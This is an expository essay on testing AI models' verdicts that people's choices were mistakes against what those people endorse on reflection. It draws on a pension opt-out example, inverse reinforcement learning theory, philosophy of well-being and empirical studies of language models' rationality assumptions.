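# Testing a machine's verdicts on human mistakes against what people endorse on reflection

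## What is a mistaken choice, and why would a machine have to identify one?

An error verdict is an AI model's statement that a particular choice was a mistake by the chooser's own standards. Software that recommends, advises or acts for people learns what they want largely from what they do, but people often do things that serve their wants badly. If the software takes every choice at face value, it will infer wants they do not have. To avoid this, it has to decide which choices were mistakes, and those decisions need some check. The obvious check is the judgement of the people who made the choices, though people do not always judge themselves accurately.

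An employer offers to match a worker's pension contributions pound for pound, up to 5% of her salary. The worker, who is in her thirties, declines. A language model given the record of her decision labels it a mistake.

The verdict may be wrong even though she turned down free money, because whether she made a mistake depends on why she did it. She may have misread the form and missed the employer's contribution, in which case the model is probably right. She may be two months behind on the rent and need all of her pay now, or she may care very little how she lives at seventy, and in either case the model is wrong. She may distrust the fund, and then the answer depends on whether the fund deserves her distrust. She would tick the same box in every case, so nobody can tell from the tick which explanation is true.

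Such cases are common. Opt-out rates among British employees eligible for automatic enrolment in a workplace pension rose to around 11 or 12%, according to Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher* (2026). In American plans for which the investment firm Vanguard kept the records in 2023, only 22% of workers earning under $30,000 collected their full employer match, against 80% of those earning $150,000 or more, as PLANADVISER reported in *Increased Nonelective Contributions Could Help More Employees Save, per Vanguard*. Tight budgets probably explain part of that gap, but a fifth of the best-paid workers didn't collect the full match either. Interviews with 119 low earners for the British government's *Low earners and workplace pension saving* revealed financial vulnerability, distrust of pensions and ignorance of the right to opt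 in or out, so the competing explanations all remain plausible.

### Mistakes and their near neighbours

A mistake is a choice that fails to serve what the chooser wanted, so many choices that onlookers criticize are not mistakes. If the worker does not mind being poor in old age, she has an unusual preference and has acted on it competently. If she wanted the cash at thirty-four and at sixty wishes she had saved, she may have changed her mind, and the choice served the wants she had when she made it. Whether she made a mistake also doesn't depend on luck. If she joins on good evidence that the fund is sound and it then collapses, she chose well even though she lost money. She would have made a mistake if she had declined because she misread the form, even though declining spared her the loss.

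Economists have a slightly wider notion, the improvable choice. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable when a planner with the chooser's information, full knowledge of her goals and perfect powers of calculation would have chosen differently. This includes every mistake, along with some choices that are not mistakes. For example, a worker who declines because comparing funds would use up a weekend may be taking a sensible shortcut, even if the planner would have done better.

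Their framework also distinguishes misunderstanding the options from understanding them but choosing badly. A person picks an action x from a set of options X. Each action leads to consequences with probabilities F, and a function u scores those prospects by her own standards. The best choice is the x that maximizes u(F). If she has the wrong options (Z instead of X) or the wrong consequences (G instead of F) in mind, for example because she misread the form, Bernheim and colleagues call this characterization failure. In an optimization failure, she understands the form but still misses the option that scores best, perhaps because she never considers the lower contribution rate that she could afford.

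The framework also allows for a failure of judgement, in which the worker scores the outcomes by some function v that is not really hers. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove such a failure. Their example is the claim that people drink too much sugar because they put too little weight on health. They argue that every way of proving this comes down to showing that the drinkers overlooked or misunderstood some consequence. This is a useful standard for error verdicts. A model's verdict that the worker cares too little about her old age does not identify a mistake unless the model can point to something she got wrong or failed to consider.

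A misunderstanding also doesn't guarantee a bad choice. The worker may misread the form and also be behind on the rent, in which case she has picked the right option for the wrong reason. Misunderstandings are fairly easy to detect, because an investigator can ask her what she thought the form offered. Bad choices among well-understood options are harder to detect. In experiments on tasks with an objectively right answer, Bernheim and colleagues found that comprehension checks missed a substantial share of the wrong choices.

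### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A machine that assumes people always choose well, and so never looks for mistakes, can misjudge what they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, gave an example in a 2019 interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*. Lee Sedol lost at Go to the program AlphaGo because he could not calculate the winning moves, but an observer who took him to be perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that assuming rationality can lead to worse conclusions about someone's goals than keeping one's initial guess.

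So the machine has to model mistakes, but a theorem limits what it can learn about them from behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) examines inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. The paper describes a person as a reward R and a planner p. The reward states her goals by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns those goals into actions, and contains all her skill and all her biases. Applying p to R gives her policy π, a full list of what she does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer knows only π and has to infer both p and R from it.

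Without further assumptions, the observer cannot infer the reward from the policy. For any policy π and any reward, some planner connects the two, such as the planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. More observation will not help, because Mindermann and Armstrong already assume that the observer knows π perfectly.

The pension form gives an example with two actions. Suppose one reward gives +1 to declining and −1 to joining, and the opposite reward reverses the signs. A competent planner picks the action with the higher number, and a reliably failing planner picks the one with the lower number. A competent worker who wants her cash now will therefore decline, and so will a reliably failing worker who wants a pension. The two would make the same choice on every form they could be given, but only the second worker is making a mistake.

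A worker who always does the reverse of what she wants is implausible, but Mindermann and Armstrong give a more realistic example in an appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely given the cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. These goals are opposites, yet calling is sensible in both cases given what she believes. Watching her play on other nights might show which goal she has, but inferring it that way requires already assuming a great deal about how people work.

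Real systems observe far less than a complete policy. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that jointly infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases from their moves around a simple grid. They noted that a few actions are often consistent with more than one set of preferences.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

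Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data. Mindermann and Armstrong tried this, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, but some of the shortest explanations were useless for finding mistakes. In one, the worker has no goals, so nothing she does can be a mistake. In another, her goal at every moment is to do exactly what she is doing, so she never errs. In a third, she wants to avoid everything she does, so she always errs. Each needs little more than a program for her behaviour itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, since it must reproduce the behaviour.

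Even if someone rules those out by hand, any pair a sensible person would accept has a counterpart in which the signs of both the planner and the reward are reversed. The counterpart produces the same behaviour, and its program is only a few symbols longer. Simplicity therefore barely separates a reasonable account of someone's goals from its exact opposite. Counting running time as well as program length does not remove the problem.

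The remaining step is weaker, and Mindermann and Armstrong call it a conjecture. They hold that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones, partly because it must fix the size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture could be false, because a very complicated account can still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour if human brains do divide into something like goals and planning. Even then, the mirror image of the sensible account would be only a few symbols longer, which is a weak basis for a verdict about somebody's pension.

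In most sciences the remaining ambiguity would be harmless. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence will ever favour one theory over the other, and either works equally well for prediction. Ambiguity about a person's goals matters because a machine may act on them. It would leave the worker's pay alone under one account of her goals but enrol her under the other.

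### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

The machine lacks a premise about how people plan. If it had a correct one, it could infer the worker's goals from her behaviour, as *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) supposes. Mindermann and Armstrong use the term normative assumption for this kind of premise, which concerns what counts as evidence of someone's values and cannot be learned from behaviour alone. People plainly have such premises, because they judge one another's mistakes every day and often agree, which by the theorem they could not do from observation alone.

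Russell thinks the theorem matters less than it seems to. In the same interview, he proposed an assumption of minimal rationality, which is that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one. An observer can start from those cases and work outwards to less obvious ones. Russell's example was Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. Logically, Kasparov might have wanted to lose every game and been so bad at losing that he kept finding the best move. But Russell argued that if someone who resigns whenever he has an obvious win can be said to want to win, the word "preference" has lost its meaning.

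This rules out the mirror images, and Russell himself described his disagreement with Armstrong as one of emphasis. But minimal rationality is also a normative assumption, and it settles few cases. It covers a person choosing between a $1,000 bill and a lump of coal, but it may not cover the pension form.

For one group of workers, the choice alone nearly shows that they made a mistake. In *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2005) concede that some mix of unobserved preferences and information could justify almost any investment choice, so they look for people whose choices no such mix could justify. They study American employees over 59½ at seven companies, who could withdraw their retirement savings at any time without penalty. These workers could contribute, collect the employer's match and withdraw their own money soon afterwards, so neither debt nor indifference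 to old age was a reason to refuse. In the published version of 2011, 36% of them at the average firm passed up part of the match, losing an average of 1.6% of their pay. Telling a random group of employees what they were missing raised contribution rates by a tenth of a percentage point.

Even here, the verdict assumes that people prefer more money to less and that the money is worth the effort of a phone call. Few would dispute that. But the argument fails for a woman in her thirties who cannot touch the money for decades. To judge her choice, a model would need much richer assumptions about debt, trust and time.

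### Language models as a source of assumptions

In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong proposed assuming that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that other person. In *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* (2023), he argued that human writing is full of descriptions of motives, and that a language model trained on it could supply the missing premises.

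He tested the idea on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with two prompts in which Kasparov moves his queen to one square when another would have been better. Each prompt ends with the question of whether Kasparov really wants to win. In the first, he is playing the computer Deep Blue for $700,000. GPT-3's answer was that he definitely wanted to win, which makes the move a mistake. In the second, he is playing his young daughter, whom he hopes to encourage. GPT-3's answer was that nobody could be certain, but that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning. If so, he might have intended the weak move.

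These answers are sensible, and they show that context can support conclusions that behaviour alone cannot. But they are weak evidence. Armstrong tried only a few other cases, all of them obvious to any reader, and the prompts contain much of the answer. Both tell the model that the move was poor, and the second nearly gives Kasparov's purpose, whereas nobody has told the model why the worker ticked the box.

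The model's answers may also depend on whose assumptions it has absorbed. A reader who repeated the Kasparov prompts got the same answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, while the original version gave a wide range of unhelpful replies. Some of the good sense apparently came from OpenAI's training choices, and other choices might have produced other assumptions. Armstrong himself cautioned that the method works on descriptions, so a machine could use the words "human flourishing" fluently and still have a different concept of it than people do.

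Models have improved a great deal since. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. That is impressive, but predicting what people prefer is different from judging whether one of them failed to get it. A model that understands very well what most workers want could be all the more confident in a wrong verdict about a worker who wants something else.

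The verdicts therefore need to match what the choosers would say on reflection, once they understood the choice and had thought it over free of pressure. Asking them outright is not enough because, as Mindermann and Armstrong warn, people's assessments of their own rationality shift with their history and with how the question is presented. Evidence can come from four sources. Informed re-choice lets the worker decide again after learning what the match is worth, or how declining it conflicts with her other decisions. Later regret is her wishing, perhaps at sixty, that she had joined. Self-report is her direct answer to whether declining was a mistake, and why. Third-party consensus is agreement among observers that she chose wrongly.

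## What would it mean for a person to endorse a verdict on reflection?

Nobody can directly observe the worker's own judgement on reflection, so all four kinds of evidence are proxies for it. Philosophers have used such judgements for decades, mostly to explain what makes something good for a person. They disagree about how much the person must know and which of her attitudes should count, and those disagreements can change the answer in the pension case.

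### Advice from a better-informed self

People's wants often reflect ignorance or confusion, so Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines an improved version of a person A, called A+. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings, and reasons faultlessly about how to get what he wants. A+ may want quite different things for himself. For instance, he has no wish to learn more, since he has nothing left to learn. Railton therefore asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ found himself in A's position.

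Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. In Railton's view, the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects those facts.

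By this standard, the model is right about the pension form if the worker's better-informed self would want her to have joined. But if that self knows the fund will collapse, she will be glad the worker stayed out, even if the worker did so only because she misread the form. Full information is a good guide to what would have benefited the worker, but it makes the judgment of whether she made a mistake depend partly on luck.

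Richard Brandt, whose work Railton drew on, described a process instead of an adviser. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed that a person test her desires by vividly and repeatedly calling the relevant information to mind. He counted the desires that survive as rational, whatever they are for. If the worker goes over the pension figures every evening for a month and still wants the cash, her desire is rational by this test. An investigator could attempt something like this, whereas no one can consult A+.

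Several philosophers doubt that "fully informed" describes a possible state of mind. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable, and the essayist Gwern reconstructed his argument in *Against utilitarianism*. To compare a life with a pension and a life without one, the adviser must know what each is like, and descriptions won't be enough if people can learn some things only by living through them. If she lives both lives in turn, she brings memories of the first to the second, and poverty at seventy is presumably different for someone who remembers being comfortable at that age. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she gives two judgements from two states of mind, and somebody has to decide how to combine them.

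Connie Rosati raised a similar worry about choices that shape character, which Norlin (1995) summarized in a review of her work. A person normally has to be of one sort to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and of another sort to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have no settled personality from which to prefer either. J. David Velleman argued against Brandt that the same facts may move someone differently when presented as a table of figures than as a story, so there is more than one way to be vividly informed.

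Rosati also questioned the adviser's authority. A person who lacks empathy may be unmoved by what her empathetic adviser wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to. Rosati also argued that full-information accounts tie a person to her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu replied in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motives, so an adviser who starts from her motives does not ignore her ideals.

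The usual reply to Sobel and Rosati is to require less information. Norlin pointed out that Rosati's objections apply to someone who knows everything about her options, but may not apply to someone who knows everything she is capable of knowing. Mark Murphy, whom Gwern quotes, suggested that a theory with a more modest information requirement might escape Sobel's criticisms too. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argued that what the informed self could reasonably want for the actual person is limited by what the informed self could reliably convey to her. For example, a pension adviser can tell a client the size of the employer's match and her likely income at seventy, but perhaps not what it is like to be seventy.

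A test of error verdicts loses little by requiring that people have enough information rather than all information, because no experiment could supply all of it anyway, and many of the errors in question concern ordinary facts. But somebody then has to decide how much information is enough.

### Wanting to want, and making judgements fit

More information will not help a worker who understood the form perfectly, took the cash to go shopping and wishes she were not like that. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a way to describe her. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt contrasts two drug addicts. One does not want his craving to move him, so he takes the drug against his own will. The other has never considered which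 of his desires should move him. By analogy, the shopper made a mistake if she did not want to be moved by her desire for spending money, but a worker who took the cash to pay her rent and stands by that motive did not.

This has the advantage of relying on attitudes that real people have, but those attitudes can mislead them. A worker raised to be very thrifty may be ashamed of a sensible wish to spend. Two questions raised in lecture notes from Pomona College are whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants, and why anyone should stop at the second order. Frankfurt took up a similar question in later articles. In T. M. Scanlon's description, Frankfurt's view there is that having the will one wants is a matter of identifying wholeheartedly with some higher-order elements over others. That helps with people who are wholehearted, but many people are ambivalent about their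 pensions.

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes the aim of John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium as harmony between a person's particular judgements and general principles. Suppose the worker thinks she was right to decline, but also believes that nobody should turn down free money. She can give up her judgement about the form, or she can qualify the principle by making an exception when the rent is due. Either change would restore harmony. The method can therefore show her that she must revise one or the other without showing that declining was the mistake.

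### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

These accounts work best if a person has a stable answer that ignorance or temptation hides. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, see no general reason to expect one. They cite an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. In both cases an irrelevant circumstance seems to have changed the choice, but the results don't show which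 price or which snack is the wrong one.

Infante and colleagues think that economists who nevertheless call such choices errors are imagining an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has described how this agent would reason its way to its preferences. Psychologists can explain the choices by what people were paying attention to, and calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. Infante and colleagues do accept some verdicts of error. When competing energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, a customer who pays more than she had to has made a mistake, because the options can be ranked by price, regardless of anyone's state of mind.

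Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, answered that one can talk about a person's underlying preferences without supposing an inner agent. His example is Joe, who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Those facts are enough to conclude that health matters more to him than sweets do. The conclusion is an account of what matters most to Joe, "which the agent can affirm or dispute". This would suit a machine's verdicts well, since the worker would accept or reject the model's account of her choice.

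In their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) ask, "who or what is 'the agent'?" Their Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that life's small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict with themselves. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. In the cafeteria he weighs these concerns differently, and he would have regretted having to eat fruit if he had brought too little money for cake. Asking him which Joe is the true one does not help, because his answer may also depend on whether he is at the mirror or in the cafeteria.

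Infante and colleagues are right that nothing guarantees a stable answer. But Hausman's proposal needs stable answers only in the cases where someone uses it, and an investigator can check whether Joe's answer changes by asking him in both places. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether particular people give stable answers about particular choices.

Hausman later became more cautious. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) contrasts Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned, with Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse. Gertrude plainly made a mistake by her own standards. Mary repudiates her choice the next morning, but she knew all the risks at dinner. Hausman thinks that many employees likewise make up their preferences about retirement plans on the spot, and so might judge themselves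 better off whether their employer steered them towards saving or away from it. He still defends enrolling people by default, because saving for retirement is a prudent rule that suits most people. Even if that justifies a default for thousands of employees, it is a poor reason to tell a particular employee that she made a mistake.

### When asking changes the answer

If people form their preferences when they choose, they may also form them when asked to reflect. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review the evidence that they do. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and their preferences differ according to whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking for a preference helps to form it. Railton had already noted in a footnote that giving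 someone the information needed to judge his interests may alter his psychology, and that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect them. He thought this called for caution and a theory of these effects, but did not justify scepticism.

When people reflect on a new question, they probably draw on views they already hold. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from reasons and values. The worker may never have formed a view about matched contributions, but she probably has views about debt and about depending on her children. On reflection, she could combine these into an answer, though she might combine them differently on another day.

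A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* quotes David Enoch's argument that it makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, every reading would be right and nobody would need to check. Similarly, careful reflection is worth arranging when there is a right answer for it to find. There is one if the worker misread the form, but if she has no view until somebody asks, and her view then depends on how they ask, a quiet room and an extra hour will not make it more accurate.

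Kanwal and Tran accept that preferences change and propose judging a whole course of events by the preferences the person has at the end. They write τ for the course of events from a starting time to a final time T, including what the AI system did and what the person wanted and believed along the way, and θ for her preferences at T. A function D(τ; θ) measures her dissatisfaction on looking back, and is high when she would judge that some readily available change to τ would have been better. The system's behaviour is acceptable only if D(τ; θ) is below a limit ε.

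This specifies which Joe should judge, but the choice depends on T. If T is the end of the month, the worker judges with her rent paid, but if T is when she is seventy, she may be living on very little. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, and also that measuring D involves value judgements, such as deciding which parts of the past count as open to revision.

Events may also produce the preferences that lead a person to approve of them later. A worker who saves for thirty years may come to value security, and one who doesn't may become content with little, so each could look back with approval. A system could also score well by teaching people to like whatever it did to them. Kanwal and Tran therefore add separate limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention. They also require that the system not be expected to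 make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. These limits make manipulation harder, but somebody has to choose the baseline and how much influence to allow.

### A definition that someone can test

The disputes leave five things for an investigator to specify before asking whether a person endorses a verdict:

- who judges the choice
- when they judge it
- what information they have
- what process they go through first
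- which question they answer

A setting is a full specification of all five. The worker endorses the verdict in a setting if she judges there that her choice was a mistake. Her endorsement is robust if she endorses the verdict in every setting on a list the investigator drew up beforehand. If she calls the choice a mistake in some settings and sound in others, she has no settled answer, and the investigator should record that instead of picking the answer that agrees with the model.

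The definition of a mistake narrows the list. The judge should be the worker, since the standards are hers. She should have the facts that she knew or could readily have found out when she chose, because later news about the fund would let luck affect her judgment. She should be asked whether declining served what she wanted at the time. Asking whether she would decline again is different, because a worker who has since cleared her debts could sensibly say no and still think she was right to decline before. Whoever asks her should explain the form without pressing her towards an answer or revealing the model's verdict. The best time to ask is probably soon after the choice, while she remembers her reasons.

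Even these restrictions leave room for opposite answers. Suppose the worker earns £30,000 and understood the form. Ignoring tax, joining would cost her £125 a month and add £250 a month to her pension. She is behind on her rent and dreads being poor in old age. A week after she declines, an investigator gives her both figures and asks whether declining served what she wanted. If she first works through her household budget for the coming year, she sees how little is left after the rent and says she chose well. If she first works through a budget for herself at seventy, she sees how little she would have to live on and says declining was a mistake.

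Both settings are reasonable. The judge, the date, the facts about the pension and the question are the same in both, both budgets are accurate, and nobody has put pressure on her. Asking her to do both budgets might settle the matter, but if her answer then depends on which she does last, the model's verdict has neither passed nor failed the test.

A worker who had overlooked the employer's contribution and could easily spare the £125 would probably call her choice a mistake after either exercise. The definition is therefore most useful for errors about plain facts, which Hausman and his critics agree are mistakes. It can also identify people like Joe, whose answers change with their surroundings.

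### Reflection is more behaviour

The worker's answer after an evening with her budgets is part of her behaviour, so Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem covers it. A full record of her behaviour would include her answer to every question after every kind of reflection. Even that record could be explained either by her reflecting and reporting honestly or by reflection reliably leading her to make excuses for whatever she did. Treating her considered answer as authoritative is therefore a normative assumption, and an investigator who uses it to check a model's normative assumptions is checking one assumption against another.

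Benjamin and colleagues let people revise their choices among risky retirement investments, and openly assume that the revised choices are better evidence of what people want. They think this assumption is most reasonable when people make abstract choices in a deliberative frame of mind. It is less reasonable when people can revise just before they face a temptation, since they may then revise in the wrong direction.

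Trusting the model instead would not avoid the problem. Relying on its verdict means assuming that the judgements it learned from human writing were generally sound and that they apply to this worker. She has information the model may lack, such as the state of her rent and what she was thinking when she ticked the box. The model may well be better at compound interest, but it can give her the figures before she answers. If she then rejects the verdict in every setting, we need some reason to think the model is applying her standards and not its own.

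An investigator can also test her answers by rewording the question or changing the order of the budgets. If either change reverses her answer, the investigator has reason not to rely on it. Rewording the prompt to the model can show that its verdicts are unstable, but stable verdicts could still rest on a wrong idea of what she wants. The comparison also requires her to reach her answer independently, because if the model guides her reflection, her agreement partly measures the model's influence.

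A person can endorse a verdict consistently and still be wrong. Suppose the worker grew up believing that pensions are not for people like her, and calmly approves of declining in every setting tested. She may be reporting what she values, or she may never have taken seriously the idea that she could retire in comfort. If she has a false belief about what she could afford, an investigator can correct it and ask again. If her answer stays the same, more questions of the same kind will not show whether it reflects a settled value or settled self-deception.

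## How do language models judge people's choices, and how have their verdicts been checked?

To get an error verdict, someone gives a language model a description of a choice and asks whether it was a mistake. The model returns a label, an explanation and often a confidence. For the pension form, the description might be that a 34-year-old on £30,000 declined to join a scheme in which her employer would have matched her contributions up to 5% of her salary. The model might return the label "mistake", the explanation that she gave up £125 a month because the paperwork put her off, and a confidence of 85%.

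Researchers have tested parts of this process against people's choices, observers' opinions and a human labeller's ratings. Researchers in the studies described here did not ask the people who made the choices to reflect on them and say whether they were mistakes.

### From a description to a verdict

The description may leave out the most important fact. If it omits the worker's rent arrears, the model has to rely on what is typical of such workers, and it can't recover the missing fact by reasoning. Software given only payroll records would make this error about every worker in arrears.

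The model also needs a standard of good choice, and if nobody supplies one, it will use whatever standard it learned in training. If that standard is that more money is better, everyone who declines a match has made a mistake, however short of cash they are. Some models lean this way in their own choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same gambles, varying the order, the wording and whether the odds were stated. They compared the answers with those of an imaginary agent who always takes the higher average payoff. For leading models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1, the correlation with that agent was between 0.86 and 1 (perfect agreement). For people it was 0.14, although the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, which probably brought out people's departures from the rule. A model may also judge other people by a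 different standard from the one its own choices fit.

Details about the chooser can lead a model to rely on a stereotype. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), two small models chose between sooner and later rewards while playing a heroin user. The role made the smaller model more impulsive, but it made the larger one less impulsive when that model reasoned before answering, perhaps because the model drew on stories of recovery. Neither result would help much in judging a particular heroin user.

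Accurate details may not help either. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave models facts such as a person's age, education and clinical diagnoses, then had them predict that person's responses in psychology experiments. The facts made almost no difference, even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. Giving a model the worker's age and salary may therefore make its explanation of her choice more specific but no more accurate.

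A model's explanation can also be a poor guide to whether its label is right. The smaller model in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* justified impatient choices with economic arguments that did not fit, such as the risk of inflation over a seven-day delay. The confidence attached to a label may be a number that the model writes down or the share of repeated runs that give the same label. Either way, a confidence of 85% is accurate only if about 85 in 100 such verdicts are right. Checking this requires a reference standard, the imperfect source of truth against which verdicts are scored.

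### A program that allowed for temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* made an early attempt to score such judgements, without language models. Its program infers what someone wanted from what they chose, using an explicit description of a fallible chooser.

The chooser picks each action a with probability proportional to e^(α·EU(a)), where EU(a) is the value she expects from the action and α sets how reliably she picks the best one. If α is 0, she picks at random. If her options are a café worth 2 to her and a doughnut shop worth 1, she picks the café 73% of the time when α is 1 and 95% of the time when α is 3.

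Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman added two systematic failings to this random error. She may hold a false belief and set off for a noodle shop that has closed. She may also give in to temptation, because she divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets her impatience. With k at 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to her, so she takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day arrives, she takes the $100 instead. A naive chooser does not foresee this reversal, while a sophisticated one does and tries to avoid the temptation.

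The program starts with a probability for every combination θ of wants, beliefs and failings. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of combinations that make the observed moves, a, likely and lower the probability of the others: P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ)P(θ). Suppose a diner heading for a vegetarian café goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If he knows where both places are, the program attributes this either to a lot of random error or to naive planning by someone who values the café somewhat more than the doughnuts. The second explanation amounts to a verdict that he made a mistake.

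Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people first saw the diner choose the café on two other occasions. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation when the diner chose the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best when the diner took a detour around it. In another experiment, 71 people saw one of the two walks without that history and wrote their own explanations. Like the program, they favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. Both results suggest that a verdict depends heavily on what the judge knows about the chooser's past.

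A third experiment showed 50 people three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. A program that doesn't account for temptation infers that the diner prefers doughnuts. The full program gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought he did. The figures are close, but the human one had a margin of error of seven points either way, so people may have been evenly split.

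All three experiments used the opinion of impartial observers as the reference standard. The diner was imaginary, so nobody could have asked him. Evans and colleagues justified relying on observers by assuming that people are good at reading one another in simple, familiar situations, but they also said that finding an alternative was a priority.

### Do models expect people to be too rational?

Researchers have to infer a language model's assumptions about human failings from its answers, because nobody writes a list of those failings into the model. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) did this for the leading models of the time in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. They asked the models to predict what a person would do in 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. At least 15 people had faced each choice.

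When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions matched the actual choices only moderately, with a correlation of 0.61, and the best model reached 0.64. Skipping the reasoning made the predictions less rational but generally no more accurate, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the odds. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to people's actual choices when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

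A model that overestimates people's rationality can wrongly call a choice a mistake or miss a real one. Suppose a model assumes that the worker is competent and keen on money, and she turns down the pension match. The model will either keep the assumption that she wants money and call her choice a mistake, or keep the assumption that she is competent, conclude that she doesn't want a pension, and find nothing wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong described this ambiguity, and here the model's training resolves it in a way that nobody deliberately chose.

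Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to wants. They used 47 decisions from an earlier psychology experiment. In each decision, someone picks a group of sweets that includes a particular sweet, X. Observers had ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. For example, taking X alone over two other sweets together is strong evidence, while taking X when nothing else is on offer is no evidence. Liu and colleagues had the models compare all 1,081 pairs of decisions and turned the results into rankings.

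GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the observers' ranking, and at 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets. The observers' ranking of the sweets correlated at 0.98 with formulas that assume a mostly rational chooser, like the one in Evans and colleagues' program but without false beliefs or temptation. People apparently expect others to be more rational than they really are, and the models reproduce this expectation.

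One task compared predictions with the gamblers' actual choices, and the other compared inferences about sweets with those of observers. GPT-4o did much better on the second, possibly because it shared the observers' assumptions, so agreement with observers is weak evidence that a verdict is right about the chooser. The gamblers' choices do not settle that either, because they show what people did and not whether they would stand by it.

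### What has changed since 2024

Newer models can predict some preferences very well. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* analyses 29,748 human choices between life stories and estimates that GPT-5.4 correctly identified the life most people prefer in 86 to 92% of pairs. GPT-5.4 could not have copied the answers, because the survey results were unpublished when the researchers ran the model.

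But there is no correct choice between two lives, so this test could not reveal a bias towards correct answers like the one Liu and colleagues found. The researchers also say they cannot establish whether the model knows particular individuals' preferences, which it would need to know to judge that someone had made a mistake.

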